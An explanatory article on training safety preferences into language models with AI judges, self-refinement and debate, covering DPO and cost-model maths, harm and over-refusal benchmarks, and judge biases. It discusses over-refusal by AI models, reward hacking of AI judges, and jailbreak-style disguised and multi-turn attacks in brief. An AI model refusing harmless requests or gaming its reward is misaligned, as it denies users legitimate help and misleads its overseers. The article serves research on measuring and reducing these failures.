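# AI feedback, self-refinement and debate as ways to train safety preferences into language models

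## The three methods and the choices a developer faces

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Its first training, on a vast body of text, teaches it to continue text plausibly but not specifically to avoid abusive or dangerous material. Developers therefore train it further, partly to instill a *safety preference*, which is a tendency to give the less harmful of two possible answers while still helping where help is harmless. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training a safety preference means changing those probabilities to make harmful answers rarer without making useful, harmless ones rarer.

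In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Three kinds of methods use language models for that work instead. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an *AI judge* compares or scores the answers. In *self-refinement*, one model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. In *adversarial debate*, one player defends an answer, another attacks it and a judge decides who wins. In *multi-agent debate*, a loosely related method, several models read one another's answers and revise their own, usually without opposed rewards.

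Debate is the oldest of the three methods. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it, with a human judge, for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided; the paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Four years later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. The model applied a *constitution*, a written list of about ten principles, first when criticising its own answers and then when choosing between pairs of them. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave self-refinement its name and general form. It applied the method to finished models, without further training, on seven tasks ranging from code optimisation to inventing acronyms, none of which tested safety.

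### A barking dog

A user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog barking. Draft A gives some sound advice about talking to the neighbour, then suggests feeding the dog something that would make it ill. Draft B is a refusal to discuss the matter. Answer C suggests only lawful steps that don't hurt the dog: talking to the neighbour, keeping a dated log of the barking, using a mediation service and, if all that fails, complaining to the local authority.

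A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Answer C should be chosen over both drafts, over A because it is safer and over B because it is more useful. A and B are harder to rank. A judge told to pick the less harmful answer chooses B, while a judge told to pick the more helpful one may well choose A, and both are correct. Safety and helpfulness are separate scales, and a label that records only which answer is "better" doesn't show which scale decided the choice.

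Bai and colleagues had run into this problem in their earlier work with human labels. Their crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Training on many pairs that prefer B to A would teach much the same habit. Draft B is an example of *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

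The two scales also matter for interpreting results. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), human evaluators rated single answers as harmless or harmful. They rated 88% of answers harmless from a policy trained on AI labels, 76% from a policy trained on human labels, and 64% from the model both started from. This is decent evidence that AI labels can reduce harm. But a policy that answered everything with draft B would presumably have scored close to 100%, so the harmless rate alone cannot show how much of the gain came from refusing.

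OpenAI's training for GPT-5 gives each answer separate scores for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1, and uses their product, *h·s*, as the reward (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). With invented scores, draft A might get *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.08. Draft B might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for 0.10, and answer C *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 1, for 0.90. A plain average would have given draft A 0.45 even though its advice harms an animal, while multiplication keeps its reward low. But A and B get nearly the same reward for different faults, so diagnosing a model's problems requires both scores as well as the product. A refusal can score higher than B if it offers constructive alternatives, because the helpfulness score gives credit for those too.

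### Why developers looked beyond human labels

RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and as Bai and colleagues remark, nobody can read that many judgements and summarise the preferences they reflect. A person can at least read a list of ten principles. A model can use that list to label responses, and Lee and colleagues estimate that labelling with a model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

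Labels also go out of date. When a developer changes its safety guidelines, it must relabel old data or collect new data, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out from experience at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Annotators also rely on what they already know when instructions are incomplete. In one of the paper's experiments, some annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

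People don't agree very well about what is harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reviewers judged whether attackers had made an assistant say something bad. Their agreement reached at most 0.55 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's published preference data, found that crowdworkers had collected the harmlessness portion without clear guidelines on what counts as harmless. Some of their supposed attacks were innocuous questions, such as whether time flows only forward.

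Better procedures can make human labels of harm fairly consistent. Agreement among the 70 full-time crowdworkers behind *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of harm labels, rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, partly because the researchers had replaced one broad question about harm with 14 specific categories. But a developer whose guidelines change would like to avoid repeating those two months of practice and quality control.

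Another argument, that reading harmful text wears annotators down, has less support than one might expect. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), annotators reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar tasks without harmful text in only 12 of 533 surveys. The contrast with other studies surprised the researchers, and self-reports collected after each task may miss effects that develop more slowly.

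All of these methods still need people. Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harm but kept those for helpfulness, and Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the prompts of their AI grader. The methods do change the pattern of error, because human labellers disagree with one another and some of their mistakes cancel out, whereas a single AI judge with a systematic fault repeats it across the whole dataset.

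### Source and place

A developer who has decided to use AI supervision still has two separate choices to make. The first is where the supervision comes from: a judge's comparison, the model's own rewrite, or an argument between models. The second is when to apply it. The developer can use it to change the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model gives the better answer straight away. Or the developer can leave the weights unchanged and run the judging, rewriting or arguing on each live answer before the user sees it.

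AI feedback, self-refinement and debate can each be used either in training or when the model answers users, although the name RLAIF suggests training and Self-Refine suggests use at answer time. In *best-of-N*, for example, the model samples N answers, a judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this as a baseline in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with N as high as 128. Irving and colleagues meant debate for training, after which a model could simply answer, but they noted that models could also simulate debates at the time of use to strengthen their answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, have since trained a Gemini model by debate under a weaker AI judge, but they used mathematics problems, so their results provide no direct evidence about harm.

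| Source of supervision | Acting in the weights | Acting on each live answer |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's comparison | The judge marks answer C over draft A, and the pair goes into training (RLAIF) | The model samples several answers, and the user gets the one that the judge scores highest (best-of-N) |
| The model's own rewrite | The model rewrites draft A without the harmful tip, and the developer trains it on the rewrite (first stage of Constitutional AI) | The model drafts, criticises and rewrites before it replies (Self-Refine) |
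| An argument between models | One player defends the draft, another attacks it, and the verdict becomes the reward (debate training) | Models argue over the draft, and the outcome decides what the user gets |

Training takes a lot of compute once, whereas a live procedure takes extra compute for every question. Self-Refine allows up to four rounds of feedback and rewriting, so a single answer can take up to nine model calls instead of one. Rafailov and colleagues thought best-of-N impractical even for moderate N. However, a live procedure needs no training run, and a new principle takes effect as soon as somebody edits the prompt.

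Neither column helps when the critic cannot detect the fault. On mathematics, Self-Refine raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, because ChatGPT said everything looked good in 94% of instances when it checked its own working. Harmful advice, such as a tip that would poison a dog, is probably easier to spot than an algebra mistake, but that is a guess until somebody measures it on safety data.

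### From answers and pairs to weights

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest way to change the model's weights. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This number is very small, so developers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss, which training reduces, is minus that sum. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains this step by step. An answer of 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token has a log-probability of −60. Fine-tuning on answer C raises that figure towards zero but gives the model no information about what was wrong with draft A.

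The classic way to use preference pairs is to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)*. Developers usually fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂). Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for a pair is −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), so minimizing it widens the chosen answer's lead. When the labels come from an AI judge, the reward model amounts to a copy of the judge that takes less compute to run, and Lee and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation. They also tried using the judge's own rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, instead of a reward model.

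Reinforcement learning then has the policy write answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The trouble is that a reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training pairs. A policy that moves far enough away can find answers that score well without being any good, which is *reward hacking*. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for drifting from its starting point:

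$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy writes. In the second, π_θ is the policy with its current weights θ, and π_ref is the *reference model*, a fixed copy of the model before this stage of training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is also meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. It does not fully prevent reward hacking, which Kenton and colleagues still count as a central obstacle for RLAIF, and one that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy.

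*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Read backwards, this makes the reward equal to β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward, and the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the policy itself:

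$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big),\qquad \Delta_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training lowers its average over all the pairs. The prompt is *x*, the chosen answer (the winner) is *y_w*, and the rejected one (the loser) is *y_l*; *i* stands for either *w* or *l*. The fraction is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, so Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since training began. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the formula includes the penalty implicitly, through the reference model.

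Take answer C as chosen and draft A as rejected, with invented log-probabilities (natural logarithms) and β = 0.1:

| | Reference model | Policy during training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C (chosen) | −60 | −58 | +2 |
| Draft A (rejected) | −55 | −61 | −6 |

The last column holds Δ_w and Δ_l. The gap between the two changes is 2 − (−6) = 8, and β scales it to 0.8. Then σ(0.8) = 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. As the policy learns the pair, the weight on the pair's update falls, here from 0.50 to 0.31. A larger β makes this happen sooner. At β = 1, the same changes give a loss of about 0.0003, and the pair would barely move the policy further from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried β values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment.

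DPO doesn't need the policy to generate new answers during training, so it is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. Its first tests covered the sentiment of film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and short dialogues, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of them measured how often models gave harmful answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), carefully tuned reinforcement learning can do better than DPO on harder preference data, especially where the policy benefits from exploring new answers of its own.

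DPO can also make the chosen answer less probable, which matters a good deal for safety. Suppose, in the invented example, that the policy's log-probability for answer C falls to −63 and for draft A to −66. The changes are −3 and −11, so the gap is still 8 and the loss is still 0.371, yet answer C is now about twenty times less probable than when training began. The lost probability goes to other answers, and nothing in the loss ensures that they are safe. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The pairs that contributed most were those whose two answers had similar representations inside the model, and filtering them out prevented the drop. A developer who makes pairs by light editing,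 such as deleting one sentence from draft A to get the chosen answer, may be producing pairs of this kind.

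## Choosing harm benchmarks and reading their scores

A falling training loss doesn't show that a policy has become safer, so a developer also needs test prompts and a way to score the answers. It is best to fix both before generating any training data, because a developer who chooses them after seeing results can easily pick ones that make the policy look safer than it is.

One source of test prompts is PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. Researchers sometimes shorten its name to SafeRLHF, which causes confusion with Safe RLHF, a training algorithm from the same university. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) released the dataset. A score "on SafeRLHF" may involve neither the algorithm nor the dataset's labels. For example, in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100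 random prompts from the dataset, generated new answers and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge them. They describe the dataset as covering 14 harm categories, the number in its predecessor BeaverTails, but the 2024 release has 19. Comparing results therefore requires checking which release and which prompts each paper used.

### What PKU-SafeRLHF contains

The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question–answer pairs. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. For each harm category, from economic crime to animal abuse, the researchers wrote safety guidelines and sample questions, then asked a model for three new questions that break the guidelines with increasing severity. To make the questions longer and more varied, a model added motives, such as a factory owner's complaint about treatment fees placed before a question about dumping wastewater. Even so, the average prompt has only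 28.1 tokens. Because so many prompts come from the same few models and sample questions, a random split into training and test prompts probably puts closely related prompts in both sets.

Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. Annotators judged each question and answer together, so a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe. They also ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The guidelines define helpfulness as how accurate and informative an answer is and how well it follows instructions, regardless of the consequences.

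Ji and colleagues also collected single overall rankings, and policies trained on the separate labels did better. One policy trained on separate labels beat its starting model on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% for its counterpart trained on overall rankings. But the training algorithm also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels.

Each unsafe answer also has a severity level. Minor harm can be put right without outside help, moderate harm needs professionals or the government to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The levels depend on the scale of the consequences, and the guidelines list the abuse of a single unprotected animal as minor, so Draft A in the barking-dog example would get that label. Two policies with the same rate of harmful answers can differ in how severe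 those answers are, so the levels are worth reporting separately.

Annotators chose each label after seeing GPT-4's proposed label and analysis. Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 in 82.3% of cases and with researchers in 83.8%. The first figure would probably have been lower if the annotators had worked without GPT-4's suggestions. Because those suggestions probably influenced the labels, a judge from the GPT family may share some of the dataset's mistakes, and its agreement with the labels is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it looks.

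Rankings are noisier than safe/unsafe labels. In the larger release of *BeaverTails*, crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe but only 60.91% of the time on harmlessness preferences, where random choices would agree about 50% of the time. No judge can be expected to match such rankings closely.

### From labels to a cost model

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness labels train a *cost model*, which gives a higher number to a more harmful answer. For one pair of answers, the loss that Dai and colleagues use is

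$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_wC_w)-\log\sigma(s_lC_l)$$

Here *C_w* is the cost of the more harmful answer and *C_l* the cost of the less harmful one. The "winner" is therefore the worse answer, whereas in DPO it is the preferred one. The sign *s* is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term ranks the more harmful answer above the less harmful one, and the other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

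Suppose the model gives draft A a cost of 2 and answer C a cost of −3. The three loss terms are 0.007, 0.127 and 0.049, which add up to 0.18. If both costs are 4 higher, the order is still right and the first term doesn't change, but answer C's cost is now 1, on the wrong side of zero, and the loss rises to 1.32. Without the two sign terms, the model could rank answers, but its costs wouldn't show which ones were safe.

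The cost model is better at separating safe answers from unsafe ones than at ranking answers by harm. On data from all three rounds of their experiment, Dai and colleagues' cost model put 85.8% of answers on the correct side of zero, the line between safe and unsafe, and ordered 70.4% of pairs correctly. In the first round alone, it classified 95.6% of answers correctly. That figure fell to about 85% from the second round on, when the researchers added prompts from their own attacks on the model, which suggests that answers to deliberately difficult prompts are harder to classify. Ji and colleagues compared their cost model's scores with human grades and found that zero fell between the grades for unsafe and safe answers.

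The Safe RLHF algorithm uses both models. It maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

*R* is the reward, and *d* is a margin that the developer sets. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ when the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it when the policy is well within the constraint, so that training doesn't keep making the policy more harmless by making it less helpful.

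Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but found this hard to enforce and limited the average instead. The average can be below zero even when some answers are seriously harmful. For example, if 90 answers have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of 10, the mean is −0.8. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

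The same weakness affects mean cost as an evaluation score, so a developer should also report the share of answers with a cost above zero. The cost model used to train a policy should not also grade it, because the policy may have learned that model's errors. Dai and colleagues also had crowdworkers label answers to a separate set of prompts.

### Other prompt sets

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings. The researchers used the instructions to develop an attack, searching for a single piece of text that would make a model comply with as many of them as possible. The paper notes that most safety-trained models refuse such requests when asked directly, so the instructions are an easy test when used without the attack.

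*HarmBench* (2024) combines attacks and scoring in one framework and reports first results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. It includes both plain requests and *contextual* ones, which place the harmful request in a realistic situation. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this kind of framing makes attacks considerably more successful. HarmBench also includes a trained classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless, so different laboratories can score them the same way. It is designed to measure refusal under attack, so it does not test for over-refusal.

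WildGuardMix covers 13 risk categories and contains both harmful and harmless prompts. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built it in *WildGuard* to train and test classifiers, but its prompts can also test a policy. They collected tricks that real users had played on chatbots, then rewrote plain requests using two to seven of them at a time. In the dog example, the user might claim to be a novelist whose villain needs a convincing method and write several paragraphs before asking. Rao and colleagues also disguised harmless requests this way, so a policy cannot do well just by refusing anything that looks like a trick.

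The synthetic prompts that come with answers in the training part include 4,489 harmful disguised prompts and 4,339 harmless ones. Each group needs its own result, because the harmful prompts measure harm and the harmless ones measure over-refusal. A developer who draws prompts at random and reports one score mixes the two measurements.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a dedicated test of over-refusal, with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, in ten groups of 25. One asks for the best way to gut a fish. The test also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing safe ones as little as possible, for instance turning a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) into one about killing a person. The unsafe questions catch models that answer everything. But every prompt is a single English sentence, and the unsafe questions are there to validate the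 safe ones, so they are not a full test of harm.

| Test prompts | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Less harm in 19 categories of mostly direct requests | Disguised requests and over-refusal |
| AdvBench, without attacks | Refusal of blatant requests | Almost any harder case |
| HarmBench, with attacks | A preference that survives the attacks tried | Newer attacks and over-refusal |
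| WildGuardMix, scored in two groups | Less harm from plain and disguised requests, with harmless ones still answered | Attacks spread over several turns |
| XSTest | Fewer refusals triggered by alarming words | Harm under attack, and long or non-English prompts |

### A policy that refuses everything

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer, even when the prompts contain no elaborate attack. *Mean cost* is the average output of a cost model. The *refusal rate on harmless prompts* measures over-refusal. *Win/tie/lose* figures come from a judge that compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie.

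Two hypothetical policies each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The first refuses every prompt in one sentence. The second, more careful policy gives harmful answers to four of the harmful prompts and refuses three of the harmless ones. To compute win rates, a judge compares each policy's answers with those of a base model, which answers 50 of the harmful prompts harmfully, including the four on which the careful policy fails. The judge considers only harm and calls a tie when both answers are harmful or both are safe.

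| Measure (invented figures) | Refuses everything | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% | 4% |
| Mean cost on harmful prompts | −9 | −7 |
| Harmlessness against the base model (win/tie/lose) | 50/50/0 | 46/54/0 |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | 100% | 3% |

The useless policy does better on three of the four rows. If the judge instead compared the two policies for helpfulness on the harmless prompts, the careful one would win 97 times and tie three times. A claim about a safety preference therefore needs at least one number from harmful prompts and one from harmless prompts.

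A harm classifier can't identify refusals, as Rao and colleagues explain, because both a refusal and a proper answer to the question about the Python process are harmless. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" is also unreliable. On answers to XSTest prompts, a keyword detector reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the best) of 71.0, against 98.1 for GPT-4. Röttger and colleagues put partial refusals, such as an answer that declines and then helps anyway, in a separate category. Their scheme counts an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal, while OpenAI's helpfulness score for GPT-5 gives credit for constructive alternatives, so a policy trained towards one definition can score poorly under the other.

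The system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message, must also stay the same across a comparison. Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, even though the weights were identical.

### What a win rate measures

A win rate depends on both models being compared. On WildGuardMix prompts, Sun and colleagues' method won 61% of comparisons with one baseline and 52% with another. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were. A judge may prefer one safe refusal to another because it is more polite, so a model can win nearly every comparison without producing fewer harmful answers than its opponent. To interpret an 80% win rate, the reader also needs to know how often the opponent's answers were harmful.

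Elo scores convert many pairwise results into one scale, but they are relative to the models in the pool and depend on the judge. Three rounds of Safe RLHF raised a model's helpfulness score by 364 points when humans judged and by 245 when GPT-4 did. Dai and colleagues call the two sets of evaluations almost consistent, but the difference is fairly large. By the usual Elo formula, those gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the starting model.

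The order of the answers can also affect the score. Suppose a judge compares two models on 100 pairs of answers, and 80 pairs have a clear winner, 40 for each model. In the other 20, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. If the same model always comes first, it wins 60 to 40 even though the two are equally good. Sun and colleagues alternated the order and averaged the results, which removes this advantage. A stricter procedure is to judge every pair in both orders and count a verdict that flips as a tie, which here would give each model 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses.

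Length is harder to deal with. An AI judge may mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one, and critique-and-rewrite methods tend to add explanations and caveats. Some reward for length is deliberate. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, a refusal with safety advice is more helpful than a bare apology, and a shorter answer is better only when both contain the same information. A developer can test whether a judge also rewards padding by adding empty sentences to the baseline's answers and checking whether the win rate changes. The developer can also compare only pairs of similar length, though this discards data.

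### How much 100 prompts can show

With *n* independent prompts and a true rate *p*, the standard error of a measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 100 prompts and a rate near 50%, this is 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. A measured win rate of 55% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 65%. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the interval, and narrowing it to 3 points either way takes nearly 1,100 prompts.

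Suppose one model gets 48 wins, 12 ties and 40 losses against another on 100 prompts. Its lead is 8 points, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either side, so the second model could well be better. Judging each pair in both orders helps reduce position bias, but the sample is still 100 prompts.

Rates near zero have narrower intervals, but the differences of interest are smaller too. Five harmful answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. Even 0 out of 100 only rules out rates above roughly 3%, and a rate just below that could mean many harmful answers for a service with millions of users. These intervals also assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

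### Unreliable judges and ageing benchmarks

Some judges make errors far larger than the sampling error. Ji and colleagues ran several moderation tools on their own labelled data. OpenAI's moderation service at the time caught 5% of the unsafe question–answer pairs, Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, caught 11%, and Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87%. If a policy gave harmful answers to 40% of prompts, a judge as insensitive as OpenAI's service would report about 2%. Tools designed around abusive or explicit language presumably missed so many pairs because instructions for a crime can be polite.

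More recently, Lin, Shen and colleagues collected 11,100 answers to 12 kinds of request for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). The answers came from 11 model configurations, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and people scored them for harm. The researchers then used Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance agreement, to compare each judge with the human labels. GPT-4o reached 0.76. ShieldGemma-9B, a safety classifier, reached 0.35, and Llama Guard 3, a successor to the tool that did well on Ji and colleagues' data, scored about zero. A judge that does well on one set of answers evidently may not do well on another.

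The figure for GPT-4o may be a little generous. Lin and colleagues sent an answer for a second human review when the first human score differed too much from the score of GPT-4o or another AI judge. The reviewers didn't see the AI scores, but the procedure was still more likely to correct human errors that GPT-4o disagreed with than errors it shared.

WildGuardMix's human annotators agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal (Fleiss's kappa of 0.72) than on whether it was harmful (0.50). A developer can reasonably expect a good judge to count refusals accurately. For harm, it makes sense to label a few hundred of the policy's own answers by hand and report how often the judge got them wrong.

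Lin and colleagues' data also indicate which tests can still distinguish good models from better ones. They started from 100 harmful goals in a collection similar to AdvBench. Plain requests produced harmful answers 4.9% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the suffix attack from the AdvBench paper and 58.8% for an attack spread over several turns of conversation. The attacks were not all tested on the same mix of models, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

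Plain AdvBench requests leave almost no room for improvement in a model that already has safety training. Any method could achieve at most a drop from 5% to zero, which is barely detectable with 100 prompts. The direct requests in PKU-SafeRLHF probably have the same problem with strong models, but they remain useful for weak ones. Alpaca-7B, the starting model for Safe RLHF, gave harmful answers to 53% of Dai and colleagues' own test prompts. HarmBench stays useful for longer if developers run it with new attacks. The disguised prompts in WildGuardMix are a harder test than plain requests, although they have been published and may now be in a model's training data.

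XSTest was already fairly easy for GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which fully or partly refused 21 of the 250 safe prompts. It is now more useful for detecting a rise in unnecessary refusals than for ranking models. A policy that refused 5% of these prompts before safety training and 30% afterwards has learned to react to wording rather than meaning, regardless of its attack success rate.

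## Generating preference labels with an AI judge

After settling on the tests, a developer makes the training data. RLAIF replaces the human labels of RLHF with AI labels and can leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Many of its failures therefore start in the labels, and a developer can still catch them there before training.

### From a prompt to a soft label

The pipeline starts with prompts, and for the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used 182,831 that were meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest after seeing examples. A policy trained only on such prompts learns when to hold back but rarely sees a case where it shouldn't, so the researchers mixed in 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. A developer worried about over-refusal would also want harmless prompts that sound dangerous,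 as long as they don't overlap with the test set.

A model then writes two answers to each prompt. Bai and colleagues sampled both from the model they would later train with reinforcement learning. They suspected this works better because the reward model learns from the kind of answers it will have to score, at least early in that training.

Next, the judge sees a few worked examples of the task, followed by a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, the two answers and a principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle is a question about which answer is less harmful, followed by an instruction to pick the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

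The developer can take the probabilities that the judge gives the two option labels as its next token and rescale them to sum to one, so the judge doesn't have to write anything. The result is a *soft label*, such as 0.75 for one answer and 0.25 for the other, whereas a *hard label* records only which answer the judge picked.

Judges often favour a position, so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the two results. Here is how that might go for the two drafts about the barking dog. The principle asks for the less harmful answer, the judge replies "1" or "2", and the probabilities are invented:

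| Order shown | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Draft A after rescaling | Draft B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A first | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Draft B first | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

This judge prefers the refusal (draft B) in both orders, but it is also biased towards whichever answer comes first. A developer who used only one order would get a label of 0.60 or 0.90, depending on the arbitrary choice of which draft to put first.

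Averaging the judge's labels over both orders removes position bias but can't recover information that the judge never used. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries. The largest model picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. For those pairs, the largest usually favoured the first summary, while the smallest nearly always favoured the second. Their averaged labels are near 0.5, so a weak judge produces many labels that carry little information about which summary is better. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% for the largest model to 62.7% for the smallest.

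The wording of the judge's prompt mattered less than the judge's size, at least for harm. Lee and colleagues tried ten prompts on harmlessness data, some with longer instructions, worked examples or a request to reason before answering. Agreement with human labels stayed between 69.2% and 72.1%. The best prompt was a plain question with two worked examples. Asking the judge to reason first helped only when the instructions were short.

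### From soft labels to a trained policy

The reward model learns from soft labels with a small change to the loss. If *q* is the label for draft B and *d* is draft B's reward minus draft A's, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = *q*. With *q* = 0.75, the reward model should score draft B higher by log 3, or about 1.1. With a hard label, *q* = 1 and no finite difference is large enough, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart even if the judge found the choice close. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, probably because their judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so answers it gave a 75% probability were right about three times in four.

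Reasoning before answering worsens this calibration. A judge that has just written a paragraph explaining why draft B is safer will give draft B a probability close to 1, however uncertain it would have been without the reasoning. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason first, they clamped its probabilities to the range from 0.40 to 0.60. With this clamp, even the most confident label trains the preference model to score the preferred draft only log 1.5, or about 0.4, above the other. A looser clamp, from 0.20 to 0.80, helped only slightly, and without any clamp the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

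The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy against the reward model, with the usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy. The developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs with DPO, using the answer with the higher label as the chosen one.

A reward model is best judged by the behaviour of the policy trained with it, because how often the reward model agrees with people can mislead. In Lee and colleagues' harmlessness experiment, the reward model trained on human labels matched held-out human preferences 72.1% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels matched them 69.7% of the time. But people rated the policy trained with AI labels harmless more often than the one trained with human labels.

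### Early comparisons with human labels

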